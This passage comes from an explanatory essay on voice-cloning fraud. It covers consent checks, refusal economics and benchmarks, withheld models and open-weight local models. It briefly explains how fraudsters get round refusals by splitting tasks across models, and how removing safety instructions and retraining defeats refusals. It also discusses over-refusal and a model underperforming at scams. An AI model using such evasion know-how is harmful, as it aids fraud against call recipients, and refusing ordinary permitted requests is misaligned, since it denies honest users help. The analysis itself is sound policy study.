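A model working only from a description is unlikely to reproduce a particular person's voice, but it might get close enough to fool someone who barely knows them. In Tang and Groh's experiment, listeners thought recordings of two different people came from the same person 26% of the time. A family member would probably be much harder to fool.

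Speech quality has also continued to improve. GPT-Live-1.1, which OpenAI opened to developers on 19 November, pronounces more languages well and keeps its voice and accent more consistent when switching between them, according to *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. This helps a traveller who mixes two languages, but it also removes an odd shift in accent that might have made a listener suspicious. The price is still $0.05 a minute, or $3 an hour, plus the cost of the background model.

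### Proof of consent

OpenAI requires more from customers who want to copy a voice from a recording. The speaker must record a fixed sentence, in one of 16 languages, saying that the voice is theirs and that they allow OpenAI to make a synthetic version of it. The request fails if the speaker departs from the script at all. The customer then uploads a sample of at most 60 seconds, and OpenAI rejects it if the speaker doesn't match the one who gave consent.

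The fixed sentence makes it much harder to copy someone from a podcast or a voicemail greeting, because that person has almost certainly never said it. But the software still checks whether two recordings match, so a good clone made elsewhere could pass, just as it could with a voice password. OpenAI therefore has good reason to check the customer too, and it limits copied voices to organizations it considers eligible.

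Microsoft asks speakers to state their full name and the name of the company that will use the voice, whereas OpenAI's sentence mentions only OpenAI. Naming the company gives an actor better evidence if someone else later uses their voice, but a recorded statement cannot cover everything the company might make the voice say. Microsoft also requires customers to apply for access and restricts how they can use custom voices.

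Other companies make access much easier. xAI's *Model Capabilities* invites developers to create up to 30 custom voices for free and use them immediately. Customers can start without waiting for a sales team, though xAI may still have consent rules.

The best-known comparison of consent checks comes from Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products. In March 2025 it examined six voice-cloning products and easily cloned voices from publicly available audio with four of them: ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. These four companies mostly relied on users to tick a box saying they had the right to copy the voice. Only Descript and Resemble AI had taken further steps to make misuse harder. Descript, for example, required a recorded statement of consent.

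A tick box stops almost no one who is willing to lie, but it also barely inconveniences honest users, so both h and u in the inequality are close to zero. The test is more than a year and a half old, and some of these companies may have improved their checks since. But a fraudster needs only one product with a weak check, so proper checks at two out of six companies may prevent little more fraud than proper checks at none.

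Stricter consent rules can also exclude the people who benefit most from voice cloning. Someone who has already lost their speech cannot read out a consent statement, and may have only old family videos as recordings of their voice. In 2024 doctors in Rhode Island used OpenAI's technology to recreate the voice of a young woman who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, using a video she had made for a school project. She would probably fail the automatic check in the current recorded-consent procedure.

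A company could make an exception when a doctor confirms the patient's condition and the patient consents in writing. Staff would have to review each case, but there would be relatively few, and the benefit to each patient could be large. People with a disease that gradually takes away speech could also record their consent and samples of their voice soon after diagnosis.

Consent checks protect the person whose voice is copied but not the people who hear the copy. A fraudster can pass the check by cloning their own voice, then use the clone to pose as a bank employee.

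### When a model refuses

A text model usually has less information about its users than a company that checks its customers, and an honest request can have the same wording as a fraudulent one.

The model therefore has to weigh probabilities. Let p be the chance that the person asking is a fraudster, L the harm if the model helps them, s the chance that a refused fraudster gives up, and v the value of the help to an honest person. Refusing is worthwhile when

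psL > (1 − p)v

Suppose one in 200 requests for a fundraising email comes from a fraudster, and help with the email is worth $2 to an honest charity. If every fraudster gave up when refused, refusing all these requests would be worthwhile only if the average fraudulent email did more than $398 of harm. If only one in ten gave up and the rest used another model or wrote the email themselves, the average harm would have to exceed $3,980. A typical phishing email does far less harm than that, because most recipients ignore it.

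The calculation changes if the request itself reveals a deception. Suppose someone asks for an email made to look like it comes from the recipient's bank, and 90% of such requests are fraudulent. The rest might come from companies that train their staff to recognize phishing. Refusing is worthwhile if the average harm exceeds $2.22, even if only one fraudster in ten gives up.

This may explain why refusals work well in some experiments and badly in others. Costello and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, which meant arguing for something false, and it nearly always refused. GPT-5 wrote the Reuters reporter's fundraising emails, which looked ordinary even though the charity was fictional.

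Companies publish some figures on how well their models refuse. On difficult examples drawn from real conversations, OpenAI scored GPT-Live-1 at 0.97 for handling requests about illicit behaviour, compared with 0.74 for the older Advanced Voice Mode. The smaller version scored 0.94, up from 0.60 for the smaller older model. On artificial prompts, both new models scored 0.97 and both older ones scored 0.63.

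These are large improvements, though the tests favour the newer models, as they did for emotional reliance. Illicit behaviour also covers much more than fraud. A model that refused everything could presumably get a perfect score, and OpenAI gives no matching figure for honest requests that the models wrongly refused, so the results provide some evidence about h but none about u.

Deception is easier to detect when a voice model holds the conversation itself than when a model only drafts an email. If a caller claims to be from a bank and then asks for a password, the voice model processes the whole exchange, including the victim's replies. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-Live check both sides of a conversation as it happens, and can steer the model's answer or end the conversation. A model can also perform poorly at scams without refusing outright, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Squire's marketplace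 experiment.

However, a fraudster can divide the work so that no single model handles much of it, as workers in scam compounds did when they used ChatGPT mainly to translate and polish text. A model that refused to translate friendly messages would be useless to millions of honest people, and the workers could still use an ordinary translation program.

### Holding a model back

Developers have also limited access by withholding a model or releasing it to only a few people. In May 2019, Dessa, a Toronto start-up, published synthetic recordings that imitated the voice of the podcast host Joe Rogan. It withheld the model, code and training data, and warned that scammers might use such technology to imitate a victim's mother or spouse.

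In March 2024 OpenAI described Voice Engine, which could copy a voice from a 15-second sample. The company gave access only to a small group of partners, including the doctors in Rhode Island, and said it had not decided whether to release the model widely. It also urged banks to stop using voices as passwords.

Two of the engineers behind the Joe Rogan imitation, Hashiam Kadhim and Rayhane Mama, are now on the team at Block that built the speech model also called Dessa. Block published recordings of the model in October 2026 and offered early access to a small group of AI safety researchers, hoping they would find risks its developers had missed.

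The three cases differ in what the delay could achieve. In 2019 few people could make a convincing copy of a voice, so withholding the model probably kept the ability from most fraudsters for a while. By the time OpenAI announced Voice Engine, someone had already made the fake Biden recording for $1. Withholding Voice Engine was therefore unlikely to prevent much fraud, although it kept a well-known company from making cloning even easier.

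Block's case is different because Dessa's main novelty is natural conversation. Outside researchers could measure how often people mistake Dessa for a human and whether it responds properly to distress, which they can't learn from Block's own recordings. If they find a serious problem, Block can fix it before millions of people have the model. This benefit remains even if fraudsters can find a substitute.

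Delay also helps if other people use the time to prepare. Suppose a model would add $1 million of fraud a month until banks replaced their voice passwords. Holding it back for six months would save up to $6 million if the banks replaced the passwords in that time. If the banks did nothing until the release, the same losses would occur six months later.

### Models that run on a laptop

A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can check requests, keep records, ban a customer or change the rules. The developer loses most of these controls when someone else has the model's parameters. That person can remove the model's safety instructions and often retrain it so that it no longer refuses requests.

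A model can run on a user's own computer without being open-weight. According to Block, Dessa runs on a MacBook Pro with an M4 Max chip, although Block hasn't offered the parameters to the public. A company can bind a few researchers by contract, but it can't realistically supervise thousands of laptops. Running a model locally also benefits honest users. A patient can describe their symptoms without sending a recording to anyone, and a person who depends on a synthetic voice can still speak when the internet connection fails.

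Some developers of open voice models have tried to prevent voice cloning by withholding part of the model. In 2025 the French laboratory Kyutai released a text-to-speech model without the component that turns a recording into a numerical summary of the speaker's voice. Users could choose from a library of ready-made summaries but could not make new ones from recordings. This limit had little effect on the model's other uses. In January 2026, however, Kyutai released Pocket TTS, a much smaller model that can clone voices and runs on an ordinary laptop processor.

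Open voice-copying models are probably good enough that restrictions on commercial products can't stop a determined fraudster from copying voices. In 2025 Resemble AI, one of the two companies with better safeguards in the Consumer Reports test, released an open model called Chatterbox that copies a voice from a few seconds of speech. In a comparison the company published, about 64% of listeners preferred it to ElevenLabs' commercial system. Resemble AI had an interest in the result, and preferring a voice isn't the same as mistaking it for a particular person, but the gap between open and commercial models does not seem large.

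Open models appear to be further behind in live conversation. Moshi and PersonaPlex, which had trouble with timing in Bastani and Modarressi's test, are both open-weight. OpenAI reports that GPT-Live beats its previous speech model by 30 percentage points on a test of full-duplex conversation, but it doesn't compare GPT-Live with open models. It is therefore uncertain how many months separate open and closed systems.

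The gap may not last. Dessa can run on a laptop, which suggests that natural conversation doesn't require a data centre, and Block trained it on a single cabinet of 72 AI chips. Anderljung and Hazell list limits on the resources needed to develop AI as a possible restriction. But a limit low enough to stop a project of this size would also stop much ordinary research.

Controls on hosted models can prevent some misuse even if good open models are available. The scam insiders in Gressel and colleagues' study relied on ChatGPT, evidently for convenience, although they could have used an open-weight model. A person who wants to play a cruel trick on a former partner is even less likely than an organized gang to install unfamiliar software.

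The developer of a hosted service can also correct a mistake, but an open release is almost impossible to reverse. In August 2025 Microsoft released VibeVoice, an open model that generates long conversations between several speakers. Within weeks Microsoft found that people were using the model in unintended ways and disabled the public code. By then users had made their own copies, which Microsoft could not withdraw.
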